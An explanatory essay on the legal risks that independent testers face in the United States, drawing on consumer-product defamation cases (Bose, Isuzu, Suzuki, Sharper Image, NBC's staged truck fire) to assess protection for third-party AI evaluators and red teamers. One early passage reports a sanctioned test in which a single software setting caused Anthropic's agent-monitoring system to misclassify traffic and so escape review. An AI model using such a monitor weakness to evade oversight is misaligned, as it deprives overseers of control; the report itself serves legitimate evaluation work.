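# Legal protection for independent testers as a model for third-party AI evaluation

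## What do independent testers do, and what legal risks do they run?

Independent testers examine products they did not make. Consumer magazines test cars and washing machines, reviewers test phones, and security researchers look for flaws in software before criminals find them. Third-party evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer, now test AI systems too, with or without the developer's permission. Much of this work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Red teaming draws on adversarial testing in computer security, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), and red teamers generally try to map all the ways a model could cause harm.

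In the United States, an independent tester has to consider hacking and copyright statutes, the contract attached to the product, defamation law and, if employed, employment law. How these apply is often unclear. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) attributes this to broadly worded statutes and the small number of cases that American courts have decided.

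### Why outsiders test, and what developers want to protect

Developers test their own models before release, and they know them better than any outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why internal testing is not enough. First, a company cannot foresee every effect its system will have, and a close-knit team tends to dismiss its own doubts. Second, the company has a conflict of interest, because it must decide whether a product is too risky to ship while competing to ship it. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

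Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also point out that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any company employs to do so, and that they come from places and professions not represented among developers' own staff. The public also cannot simply trust developers' own results. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, outsiders could not validate what companies reported about their internal red teaming because the companies did not release reproducible evaluations.

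There is some evidence that outside testing works. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers fixed them before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper test, in which one employee of METR, an evaluation organization, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that the AI developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One flaw was that changing a single software setting made the monitoring system misclassify the agents' traffic, which greatly lowered the chance that anyone would check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to a person without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

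In all these cases the developer had given the testers access, so the cases are good evidence for testing with inside access and weaker evidence for uninvited testing. The argument for uninvited testing rests more on the number of testers and their independence. The most independent testers usually have the least access, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that public information about a model is often misleading and can leave out serious underlying risks.

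Developers have several good reasons to limit testing. An evaluator working in a developer's offices may overhear trade secrets, which give their owner an economic advantage because the public does not know them. Training data and usage records can contain personal information about users. Details of an unfixed flaw help attackers, and the damage may also affect other models, since a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) written for one model can often be reused on others. Developers also have difficulty distinguishing a researcher who asks a chatbot for malware from a criminal who does the same.

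Developers also worry about lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as outside assessment is voluntary, a company that invites it takes on legal exposure it could avoid by refusing.

These interests are relevant to how a test is run and which details are published, but they are a poor reason to hide a bad result. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue that redactions should protect sensitive information without concealing findings merely because they embarrass the developer. Bommasani and colleagues add that the industry could disclose more with little downside, for instance information that a developer's competitors already have.

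### Four kinds of tester

Uninvited researchers buy the product or open an account like any customer, without asking permission. Their main connection to the developer is the terms of service, the contract that users accept to use a product and that forbids certain uses.

An evaluator working under an agreement with the developer gets more access but may be less free to disclose findings. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The agreement often includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep what the evaluator learns confidential. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues class contractors as "second-party" evaluators and value third parties for their lack of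 commercial and contractual ties to the developer. Other writers use the broader sense defined above and count anyone outside the company as a third party.

Reviewers and journalists test products to inform readers, or report on tests that others ran. This often requires only ordinary use of the product, so most of the legal risk comes from publishing.

The insider is a current or former employee or contractor of the developer who knows of a safety problem from their work. Insiders already have access, so their legal risk comes from telling others what they know. Whistleblower laws protect them only if they make a "protected disclosure", which is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who makes it and who receives it. These conditions can leave large gaps. Bommasani and colleagues observe that many existing protections focus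 on violations of law, whereas a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. The protections also may not cover contractors.

A tester's past position can still create legal risk after they move to a new one. An engineer might leave a developer and then test its product from home, as an uninvited researcher would. Park and Albert caution that a past relationship with the owner of a trade secret makes it harder to argue that the work used no inside knowledge.

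### Crimes, lawsuits and promises

A criminal case begins when the government accuses someone of a crime, and it can end in a fine, prison and a criminal record. A civil case usually begins when a private party sues. The court can order the loser to pay money or stop doing something, but cannot send them to prison for losing. Some of the laws that affect testers allow only civil suits, while others allow both civil suits and criminal charges, as Park and Albert set out.

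| Area of law | What a tester might do to raise the risk | Can it be a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Access someone else's computer without permission | Yes; private parties can also sue if they can show at least $5,000 of harm |
| Copyright | Copy, modify or run software without the owner's permission | Only if intentional and for financial gain |
| Circumvention | Get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Only if willful and for commercial or private gain |
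| Contract | Break terms of service or an NDA | No |
| Defamation | Publish a false and damaging statement of fact | Normally a civil claim |
| Trade secrets | Misappropriate confidential business information | Yes, as well as grounds for a civil suit |

Companies often decide that suing a researcher is not worth the expense or the bad publicity. In rare cases, a company sues even though it expects to lose money or lose the case, because the suit may deter other testers. A researcher who would win in court can therefore still have reason to keep quiet. Park and Albert find that institutions such as universities often prefer to avoid risk even when the research is probably legal. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where people avoid lawful work because they fear legal or other reprisal.

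The rules also differ in strength according to who made them. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and the main federal statute against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Much of the U.S. Code section that contains it, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, depends on whether a person entered a computer "without authorization". A court ruling settles what such words mean in a particular dispute and guides later cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, and every American court must follow its reading. As Park and Albert summarize the result, entering a computer without permission violates the Act, but using permitted access for an unapproved purpose generally does not.

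A company's promise not to sue testers restricts only that company. Many firms run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, but a bounty does not by itself stop the firm from suing the people who respond. Testers also need a safe harbor, a promise or rule that those who meet stated conditions will not face a lawsuit, prosecution or loss of access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed such protections for AI. The usual condition is good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The US Department of Justice used a similar condition in 2022, when it advised its attorneys not to prosecute good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking statute. That guidance does not bind the courts, and private parties can still sue.

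### One test in four steps

Park and Albert work through an example that involves most of these laws. A researcher wants to know whether a brand of home alarm is secure. A friend has one installed and offers it for testing, but the friend's subscription contract forbids security testing and reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works).

The first step is getting access. With the friend's clear permission, preferably in writing, the researcher can test the equipment in the house without breaking hacking law. If the test reaches beyond the home network, it may touch somebody else's machines, which the friend cannot give permission to test. The friend's contract does not bind the researcher, who never agreed to it. That changes if the researcher clicks "I agree" while installing the alarm company's software.

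A chatbot usually runs on the developer's computers and is available only to people with accounts, so testers have normally accepted the terms of service before they start. Having a valid account weakens a hacking claim against them but strengthens a claim for breach of contract.

The alarm researcher next probes the system by reading the messages that pass between the window sensors and the control box, working out their format, and reprogramming one sensor so that it always reports a closed window. This involves copying and modifying code, which copyright law restricts, but it is almost certainly covered by fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed uses such as research and criticism. US copyright law separately bans circumvention, which means getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work, unless an exemption applies. Most courts do not accept fair use as a defense to circumvention.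 Reading the messages does not violate this ban, but removing a security check from the sensor might, and the researcher would then need the exemption for good-faith security research.

For AI testers, the more obvious obstacle at this step is again their contract with the company. Stanford HAI found in 2025 that leading companies' terms prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness, and that their policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security.

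The third step is publication. The researcher might write a paper that quotes snippets of the alarm's code and criticizes the manufacturer for skipping basic security measures. Quoting the snippets is very likely fair use. The criticism needs more care, because a company can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that harms its reputation. It can also sue for product disparagement if a false statement about its product caused it financial loss. Truth is a complete defense to defamation, but researchers may claim more than they have tested. Writing that a company "ignored the problem for years," for example, implies that it knew of the flaw and chose to do nothing, and a laboratory test establishes neither. Even an accurate report can breach a no-benchmark clause (also called a DeWitt clause), a contract term that forbids publishing test results without the maker's consent.

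The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, helps defendants who are sued for defamation. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official had sued the newspaper over a political advertisement that contained factual errors. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Alabama courts' view that the Constitution has no bearing on private lawsuits, because a court that applies a rule of law in such a suit is exercising state power. It required public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct to prove actual malice, which means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is. Actual malice does not require ill will. Park and Albert think that findings about security would probably get the same protection as matters of public concern, though the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove varies with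 the circumstances. Some states also have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant have a weak suit over public speech dismissed early and often recover legal fees.

Finally, testers risk losing their access or their job. A company that discovers a breach of its terms is more likely to disable the account or block the user than to sue. A researcher testing an alarm still has the device after losing an account, but a chatbot researcher may have nothing left to test unless the developer has released the model for anyone to download. Some courts have held that a letter from the company's lawyers ordering the researcher to stop, combined with a ban in the contract, can make any later access unauthorized under hacking law. A developer may decline to invite a contracted evaluator back. An insider can be fired in reprisal, which is the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers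 in October 2026.

The First Amendment does not stop a private company from cutting someone off. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), two producers had made a film critical of the nonprofit that runs Manhattan's public-access television channels. The nonprofit broadcast the film and later, after a further dispute with its staff, suspended both producers from all its services. They sued, claiming that it had punished them for what the film said. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not apply to the nonprofit because it was a private body, even though New York City had chosen it to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily. The majority added that the nonprofit might still be liable under state law or its contracts. A tester who wants a right to keep an account also has to look to state law or contracts.

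## How did American consumer testers fare when manufacturers sued them?

Consumers Union, the nonprofit that tests products and publishes the results in *Consumer Reports*, was the defendant in several of the best-known American lawsuits over product tests. In 2004 its president said that it had never lost a product-defamation case, or paid damages in one, in its 68-year history, according to *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case* in the Los Angeles Times. But one case reached a final ruling 14 years after the disputed review, and another went on for eight years before the two sides settled. Consumers Union owed much of its success to the actual malice rule, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that rule applies to product reviews.

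### Bose and the wandering violin

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed several medium-priced loudspeakers, including the Bose 901, an unconventional system for which Bose had sought reviews. The magazine described some of the system's virtues but wrote that individual instruments heard through it "seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and tended to wander about the room." Bose objected, and when Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, refused to publish a retraction, Bose sued it for product disparagement.

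The trial lasted 19 days and had no jury. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984) recounts that the trial judge sided with the magazine on most points. He treated the rating of the speakers' overall sound quality as an opinion, which nobody can prove true or false. He also accepted that instruments heard through the speakers seemed large and seemed to move. But he objected to the words "about the room," because Arnold Seligson, the engineer who supervised the test, had heard the sound move back and forth along the wall between the two speakers.

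Seligson testified for almost six days and maintained that "about the room" meant "along the wall". The judge could not believe that an intelligent man understood the words that way. He concluded that Seligson had known the sentence was false when he wrote it, and had therefore acted with actual malice. A second judge calculated that Bose had lost 824 sales because of the sentence, at a profit of $129 each, or $106,296. He added $9,000 that Bose had spent trying to limit the damage.

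An appeals court reversed the decision, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. Seligson's refusal at trial to admit his mistake did not prove that he had noticed it in 1970. The Court wrote that, under the trial judge's reasoning, anyone who used a wrong word could be liable, because an intelligent speaker would have to know what the word meant. A plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

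The Court also held that appeals judges must examine the relevant evidence and decide for themselves whether it is strong enough to prove actual malice. Normally, they accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless those findings are clearly wrong. A tester who loses at trial and appeals therefore gets a fresh decision on the issue that most often determines the outcome. The tester may still lose. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the evidence in the same way and upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper.

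People often cite *Bose* for more than it decided. The trial judge had ruled that Bose was a public figure and therefore had to prove actual malice, and Bose did not contest this on appeal. The Supreme Court accepted the standard for that case but wrote, "We express no view on that ruling." Advocates of the standard still treat the decision as implicitly accepting it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights.

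The open question matters because Bose would probably have kept its damages without the actual malice rule. Under state law as the trial judge understood it, the company had to prove that the statement was false, that it disparaged the loudspeakers and that it caused a loss. He found that Bose had proved the first two, and the judge in the separate damages trial found that it had proved the third.

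### Isuzu wins on the facts and gets nothing

The next big cases involved sport-utility vehicles. Consumers Union tested the 1995–96 Isuzu Trooper by having a driver simulate an emergency swerve, and said that two wheels left the ground in 75 of 192 runs. Isuzu accused the testers of tipping the vehicle on purpose and sued for $242 million.

After a two-month trial in Los Angeles in early 2000, the jury found that eight of the 17 statements Isuzu had challenged were false, CBS News reported. According to Isuzu's own press release, which The Auto Channel published as *Jury Finds CU Made False Statements* (2000), these included the claims that the Trooper was "uniquely dangerous" and had a design flaw, and the jurors also agreed, ten to none, that the testers had driven the Trooper differently from the other vehicles.

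Isuzu still received no damages. Seven of the eight claims failed for lack of actual malice because the jury found that Consumers Union had not believed those statements were untrue when it published them. On the eighth, the jury found reckless disregard for the truth, but product disparagement also requires financial loss. On that point, Consumers Union's lawyer showed the jury an internal Isuzu memo from April 1997, according to a statement that The Auto Channel (2000) carried. The memo attributed the drop in Trooper sales during 1996 to stronger competition, too little advertising, a large stock of leftover 1995 models and aggressive leasing programs. Juries do not have to explain their verdicts, but the memo is a likely reason the eighth statement did not lead to an award.

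*A Carmaker Makes the Most of a Hollow Victory* (Eskenazi, 2000) describes how Isuzu promoted the verdict in its suit against Consumers Union, even though the verdict brought it no money. Consumers Union escaped liability, but the jury publicly rejected part of its work.

### Suzuki and the changed course

The Suzuki Samurai case raised the harder question of whether testers would have to go through a trial at all. Consumers Union tested the Samurai, a small sport-utility vehicle, in 1988. Before the formal tests began, the organization's car fell on its side during a low-speed maneuver. Consumers Union then put it through its standard accident-avoidance course.

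Suzuki's main evidence was what happened at the track. Judge Alicemarie Stotler of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California listed it in the May 2000 *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Professional drivers took the Samurai around the standard course more than three dozen times, rated it above all the other vehicles and noted "no real problem." The magazine's editor-in-chief, Irwin Landau, then said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." The technical director, R. David Pittle, asked to drive. He got the Samurai to tip up after nine more runs and after leaving the established track.

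Pittle told the head of the auto-testing division to prepare a new course that reproduced his path. One driver completed it several times without trouble. A second driver then tipped the car, and a recording captured employees cheering and someone saying "All right Ricky baby!" Landau drafted the review, which rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable," before the other vehicles had finished their runs on the new course.

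Consumers Union argued in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) that the source for Landau's remark was a disaffected former employee and that there was no evidence anyone took the remark seriously. It said that the staff had also cheered when Pittle drove without tipping the car, and that nobody had told the testers to skew the results. It added that a British consumer organization had found the same rollover risk and that more than 200 people had died in Samurai rollovers. The death count does not establish that the Samurai was worse than similar vehicles. The two sides later agreed in their settlement that government studies had put the Samurai's real-world rollover record within the range of other utility vehicles.

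The article appeared in 1988, but Suzuki sued only in 1996, after the magazine's 60th anniversary issue repeated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns." It sought $60 million. Stotler dismissed the case by summary judgment, which ends a lawsuit without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Suzuki had to show that Consumers Union had lied or been reckless, and Suzuki's evidence was not strong enough. Stotler wrote that the issue was not whether the car was stable or the test was sound.

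Stotler's reasons are useful to any tester. Suspecting that a product is dangerous before testing it is not malice, particularly for an organization whose mission is to protect consumers. Consumers Union had not committed itself to always testing every product the same way. Suzuki also argued that the organization was short of money and needed a sensational story, but a wish for profit does not prove actual malice. Disagreeing with the government does not prove it either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had concluded in 1988 that the magazine's procedures "do not have a scientific basis," but Stotler saw no reason to give that view more weight than any other opinion on test methods.

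In June 2002 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted two to one to reverse her decision. Judge A. Wallace Tashima wrote that a jury could find that Consumers Union had "sought to produce a predetermined result in the Samurai test," as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. The majority accepted that the magazine's evidence of careful reporting might prove stronger, but left that for the jury to decide.

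Consumers Union asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but in *Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S.* (2003), a majority of the eligible judges did not vote to do so. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a dissent, joined by ten colleagues, arguing that the majority had made the *Bose* rule meaningless. He reasoned that appeals judges would have to throw out a verdict for Suzuki if the evidence of actual malice fell short, so a trial would serve no purpose if they could already see that it did. He also pointed out that the original review was about 6,500 words long and disclosed the facts behind Suzuki's claim, namely that the car did well on the standard course and that the testers then made the course harder. If a publisher this candid had to stand trial, he wrote, "this is the death of consumer ratings."

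Kozinski was right about the cost of such trials, and his reading makes better sense of *Bose*. Still, disclosure did not answer all of Suzuki's complaint. The magazine had told readers how it got the car to tip, but a reader of the anniversary issue might not have learned that "easily" referred to a severe swerve on a course the testers had redesigned. As in *Bose*, much of the trouble came from the few words the editors chose to sum up a long test.

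The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in November 2003, which cleared the way for a trial, but the parties settled in July 2004. In a joint statement, published as The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004), they said that readers might have misunderstood "easily" and that Consumers Union had never meant to say that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving. Suzuki received no money. Both sides agreed not to mention the test or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, and to provide the joint statement whenever they referred people to their earlier publications on the subject.

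Consumers Union stood by its test and said it had retracted nothing. A Suzuki vice president called the clarification "a huge issue for us." Richard Samp of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Suzuki in court, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that libel plaintiffs often want a public statement that clears their name more than they want money. Ronald Collins, a scholar at the First Amendment Center, considered the outcome a loss for free speech, because publishers would still have to consider the time and cost of a lawsuit before running such a story. The Ninth Circuit's decision to allow a trial also remained in place, and the circuit includes California, where several leading AI developers are based.

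### NBC's staged fire

Suzuki and Isuzu accused a tester of rigging a test, and in 1993 General Motors (GM) could prove that NBC had rigged one. NBC's program *Dateline* had broadcast a segment on GM pickup trucks from model years 1973 to 1987, which critics said were unsafe because their fuel tanks sat outside the frame. The segment showed a crash in which a truck caught fire, but NBC had not told viewers that the truck carried incendiary devices to make sure that any leaking gasoline would ignite.

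GM sued on a Monday in February. The next night, NBC's anchors admitted on air that the devices had been used, apologized to viewers and to GM, and announced that the network would no longer put unscientific demonstrations in news reports (*NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*, Los Angeles Times). NBC also paid GM $2 million for the cost of GM's investigation, according to the media lawyer Goodale in *The Libel Suit That Never Was*. He added that NBC's lawyers and press staff apparently had not known that the fire was staged.

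NBC's test differs from the others because the network presented an arranged fire as though the crash alone had caused it. Testers may alter a product to find out what happens when fuel meets a spark, provided they report the alteration. *Consumer Reports*, for example, told its readers that it had changed the course for the Samurai.

The staged fire also distracted attention from a real dispute about safety. A week before GM announced its findings, a Georgia jury had ordered the company to pay Shannon Moseley's family $105.2 million. Moseley had died when a GM pickup exploded in a crash. Goodale thought that GM's press conference made the public see the company as the victim. The Pew Research Center survey *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) found that the admission had damaged public trust in NBC News.

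GM also sued the Institute for Safety Analysis, the Indianapolis company that had run the crash tests, to obtain its test data (Los Angeles Times, *GM Sues Company That Performed Crash Tests*, 1993). The company's lawyers argued that its head had been gathering news for NBC and so had a journalist's First Amendment protection. GM's lawyer replied that the protection did not cover him. Outside laboratories that supply results to a publisher can therefore be sued for their files even when someone else wrote and broadcast the story.

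### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers argue that a false test does harm that a later correction cannot undo. Buyers trust a respected tester because they cannot repeat the test themselves, and they may decide against a product without reading how the tester reached its rating. Samurai sales fell sharply after the "Not Acceptable" rating, and Suzuki stopped selling the vehicle in the United States in 1995. The company obtained its clarification 16 years after the review and nine years after it stopped selling the car there.

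In a statement carried by The Auto Channel (2002), Suzuki also complained that Consumers Union had singled out the Samurai to support a story decided in advance, then repeated the claims in the anniversary issue, online and on a CD-ROM about cars. The Washington Legal Foundation, in its brief supporting Suzuki, agreed that the company had a "treasure trove" of evidence of actual malice.

The argument has force, because Isuzu proved that eight statements about its vehicle were false and still received no compensation. The actual malice rule leaves some injured companies without a remedy so that fear of lawsuits does not stop testers from publishing accurate findings.

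Still, it is hard to tell how much of a sales drop a review caused. Isuzu's own memo gave four other explanations. Lost sales are also not wrongful harm if the product is dangerous, because buyers are responding sensibly to a true warning. Large manufacturers can also reply in public, as GM did with great success at a single press conference. A prompt correction would often help a wronged company more than a damages claim that takes years, because it reaches buyers while the product is still for sale.

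### Sharper Image and the early exit

Consumers Union had a much easier time with Sharper Image, a retailer that sold an air cleaner called the Ionic Breeze Quadra. Its magazine reviewed the product in February 2002 and October 2003, and described it as "ineffective." Sharper Image sued in federal court in California in September 2003, alleging that the magazine's tests were unfair and inappropriate. The next month Consumers Union asked the court to throw out the case under California's anti-SLAPP law, as it announced in *CU Files Motion To Strike Sharper Image Lawsuit Under California Anti-SLAPP Statute*.

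The letters stand for "strategic lawsuit against public participation," a suit whose main purpose is to burden a critic. The defendant does not have to prove that purpose. Under California's law the procedure works as follows:

1. Soon after receiving the complaint, normally within 60 days, the defendant files a special motion to strike. In state court this generally pauses discovery, the expensive stage in which each side demands documents and testimony from the other.
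2. The defendant shows that the lawsuit arises from speech or petitioning that the law covers, such as a published statement on a public issue.
3. The plaintiff then has to show a probability of winning. Allegations are not enough, so the plaintiff needs evidence for each part of the claim, including actual malice where that rule applies.
4. If the plaintiff fails, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees and costs.

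Sharper Image failed at the third step because it could not disprove the magazine's analysis. Judge Maxine Chesney dismissed the suit in November 2004 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Libel suit over Sharper Image product review dismissed*, 2004). The retailer later dropped its appeal and paid Consumers Union $525,000 for attorneys' fees and other costs (Boehland, *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union*). The litigation also revealed that Sharper Image had been paying a researcher $6,000 a month for work that supported sales of the device.

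The dismissal took about 14 months, compared with eight years for the Suzuki case. Even so, Consumers Union put its costs at more than $500,000, according to Parloff (2004) in *Fortune*. It recovered the money only when the case ended. A university laboratory or small evaluation group facing a similar suit would need a comparable sum or a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

Anti-SLAPP laws also have gaps, one of which is that a plaintiff can sometimes avoid paying the defendant's fees by dropping the suit early. In *S. B. Beach Properties v. Berti*, the Supreme Court of California ruled that defendants could not recover their fees under the state's anti-SLAPP law because the plaintiffs had dropped the whole suit before the defendants tried to file their anti-SLAPP motion. A company could therefore sue, frighten a tester into silence and withdraw before the tester files a motion, without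 owing anything under this statute.

Some states have no anti-SLAPP law, and the others' laws differ in the speech they cover. A manufacturer that can choose where to sue may pick somewhere with weak protection.

A tester's access to a state's quick anti-SLAPP procedure can also depend on which court the manufacturer chooses. Federal courts often hear lawsuits between parties from different states, as they did in *Bose*, and they follow their own rules on when a case may go to trial. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state's anti-SLAPP procedure can add to those rules. The Ninth Circuit has allowed defendants to use California's motion, so Consumers Union could use it against Sharper Image. In *La Liberte v. Reid* (2020), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the same motion does not apply in federal court because it makes reaching trial harder for a plaintiff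 than the federal rules do.

Finally, the motion works best against a plaintiff with little evidence. The Ninth Circuit thought Suzuki's evidence was sufficient for a jury, so that evidence would probably have survived the third step as well.

### What protected testers, and what exposed them

Testers could protect themselves most easily by describing their methods in full. Such a description figured in Kozinski's dissent, and it also helped Consumers Union defeat a suit over compact fluorescent light bulbs. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a California appeals court found no liability because the magazine had described its testing procedure and made no false representations. Readers who know how a tester reached a result can judge it for themselves, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that the tester deceived them.

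Records also helped testers, although they could help the manufacturer too. Consumers Union relied on its research, testing and editorial files to show that nobody had ordered a particular outcome, while Suzuki relied on its track recordings and written evaluations to argue the opposite. With fewer records, Consumers Union would have had fewer embarrassing remarks to explain but also less proof of good faith. Testers would do better to keep their files and assume that a jury may one day hear what they say at work.

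Changing a test after a product has passed it is the riskiest practice in these cases, but safety testers can hardly avoid it, because red teaming consists largely of altering the attack until the system fails. Suzuki's complaint suggests some easy precautions. Testers can record the reason for each change before the next run, run the new version on all the compared products before drafting the verdict, and publish the passes along with the failures. They should also state which version of the test produced the reported failure rate.

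Repeating an old finding carries a separate risk. Actual malice depends on what the publisher knew at the time of publication, so an honest mistake does not become malicious when someone later points it out. But if the publisher repeats the finding, a court can consider what it has learned since. The Suzuki case depended on what Consumers Union knew in 1996, after years of criticism from regulators, including NHTSA. The Ninth Circuit majority considered how Consumers Union had responded to that criticism when it asked whether the organization had purposefully avoided the truth. A tester who reprints a result should first check whether it has survived later objections.

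Corrections have a limited role, but they make sense when the finding is wrong or the wording goes further than the evidence. NBC's apology ended its case within two days, but NBC had no defense. Consumers Union refused to retract its statements about Bose and Suzuki and never paid damages to either. Still, it would have lost little by changing "about the room" to "along the wall" in its review of the Bose speakers in 1970.

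### Is the actual malice rule still secure?

The rule from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* has powerful opponents. Justice Clarence Thomas has called on the Supreme Court since 2019 to reconsider it, but the Court has so far declined. In March 2025 it refused to hear an appeal by the former casino owner Steve Wynn, who had asked it to overrule *Sullivan*. In the summer of 2026 it refused to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, as Techdirt reported in *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026). These refusals leave the rule in force without endorsing it, so another plaintiff can try again. In November 2026 the Free Speech Center's *Amidst election noise, some good news for the First Amendment* (2026) still described *Sullivan* as a safeguard for the right to question and debate.

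The rule's limits are a more immediate concern than its repeal. It protects people who criticize public officials and public figures, but private plaintiffs can usually win compensation by proving a lesser degree of fault. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, because the *New York Times* had falsely reported that he was at the scene of a fatal shooting. The journalist Dan Kennedy, in *Times v. Sullivan*, cited the verdict to show why the distinction between public and private figures matters. He expected the newspaper to appeal at least the $7.5 million in punitive damages.

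The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether Bose was a public figure, because Bose did not dispute it on appeal. Suzuki likewise agreed before the trial judge that it had to prove actual malice, and the Ninth Circuit declined to say whether that standard applies to product disparagement. A future plaintiff could contest both points.

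## Would defamation law protect a published AI test result?

In the United States, evaluators who describe a test accurately and show their evidence have strong protection against suits for defamation or product disparagement, even if the developer has good reasons to criticize the method. They have less protection if they misdescribe the test or claim more than it measured. Courts worked out these rules in disputes over drugs, academic research, anti-malware software and gunshot detectors, so applying them to an AI evaluation involves some guesswork.

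### Facts and opinions

A developer that sues must identify a false statement of fact. Courts protect pure opinion because nobody can prove it false, but a writer cannot turn an accusation into an opinion just by calling it one. The Supreme Court made this point in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), and the Second Circuit's *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013) repeats its example that saying "in my opinion John Jones is a liar" is no different from saying that he is one.

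Judges ask how readers would understand a statement. New Jersey courts consider its content, whether it can be verified, and its context, as the Third Circuit explains in *Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023). If a statement could be either fact or opinion, the state's courts treat it as opinion. An opinion based on stated facts gets the most protection, because readers can look at the facts and disagree. An opinion that implies undisclosed facts can lead to liability if those facts are false.

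A test report usually contains both statements of fact and opinions. "The model gave unsafe answers to 120 prompts" is a statement of fact, while "schools should not use it" is an opinion. Conclusions such as "this model is less safe than its rivals" are harder to classify because they sound factual but depend on how the testers chose the prompts and scored the answers.

### Disputed findings in scientific journals

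ONY and Chiesi sell competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi paid for a study of hospital data, and in 2011 a group that included three of its medical consultants published some of the findings in the *Journal of Perinatology*. They reported that babies who received ONY's drug were 49.6% more likely to die than babies who received Chiesi's. ONY complained that the authors had left out how long the babies stayed in the hospital, although they had presented those figures at a conference in 2007. According to ONY, the figures would have shown that the babies on Chiesi's drug were healthier to begin with.

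ONY sued for false advertising and injurious falsehood, among other claims, and lost without a trial. The Second Circuit accepted that evidence can, in principle, prove or disprove scientific conclusions, but treated them as closer to opinion because scientists expect to revise them and judges are poorly equipped to settle scientific disputes. The protection applies when the authors draw their conclusions from non-fraudulent data, describe the data and methods accurately, and write on a subject about which scientists legitimately disagree. The authors had also disclosed Chiesi's funding and warned that different doses might explain the result, which helped the defense.

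Chiesi and its distributor had also promoted the article. The court found no liability for that either, because ONY did not allege that the promotional material misstated the findings. The court added that the case would have been harder if the material had distorted the findings.

Ten years later, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reached a similar result. Pacira earned nearly all its revenue from Exparel, an anesthetic for pain after surgery. The February 2021 cover of the journal *Anesthesiology* described the drug as "not superior" to standard local anesthetics, and three articles inside supported the claim. Pacira alleged that one article had picked unfavorable studies and combined their results improperly, and that another had ignored a relevant procedure.

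The Third Circuit answered that Pacira had confused verifiability, which is whether a statement can be true or false, with reliability, which is whether its basis deserves trust. Pacira's complaints were about reliability, which scientists can argue over in print but which does not support a disparagement suit. The context also favored the authors, because the journal's readers were specialists who could see the data and methods. The court gave the same protection to a podcast and to a training course that called the drug "inferior", a description based on an article's finding that standard anesthesia did better in 11 of 12 trials.

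This distinction would help AI evaluators, because developers often object that a test is unreliable, for example because its prompts were unrealistic or its automated grader was crude. But the court declined to hold that everything in a scientific journal is immune, and it noted that a conclusion drawn from falsified data can still lead to liability. It also cited another court's suggestion that a statement may count as verifiable once scientists have reached a consensus on the issue.

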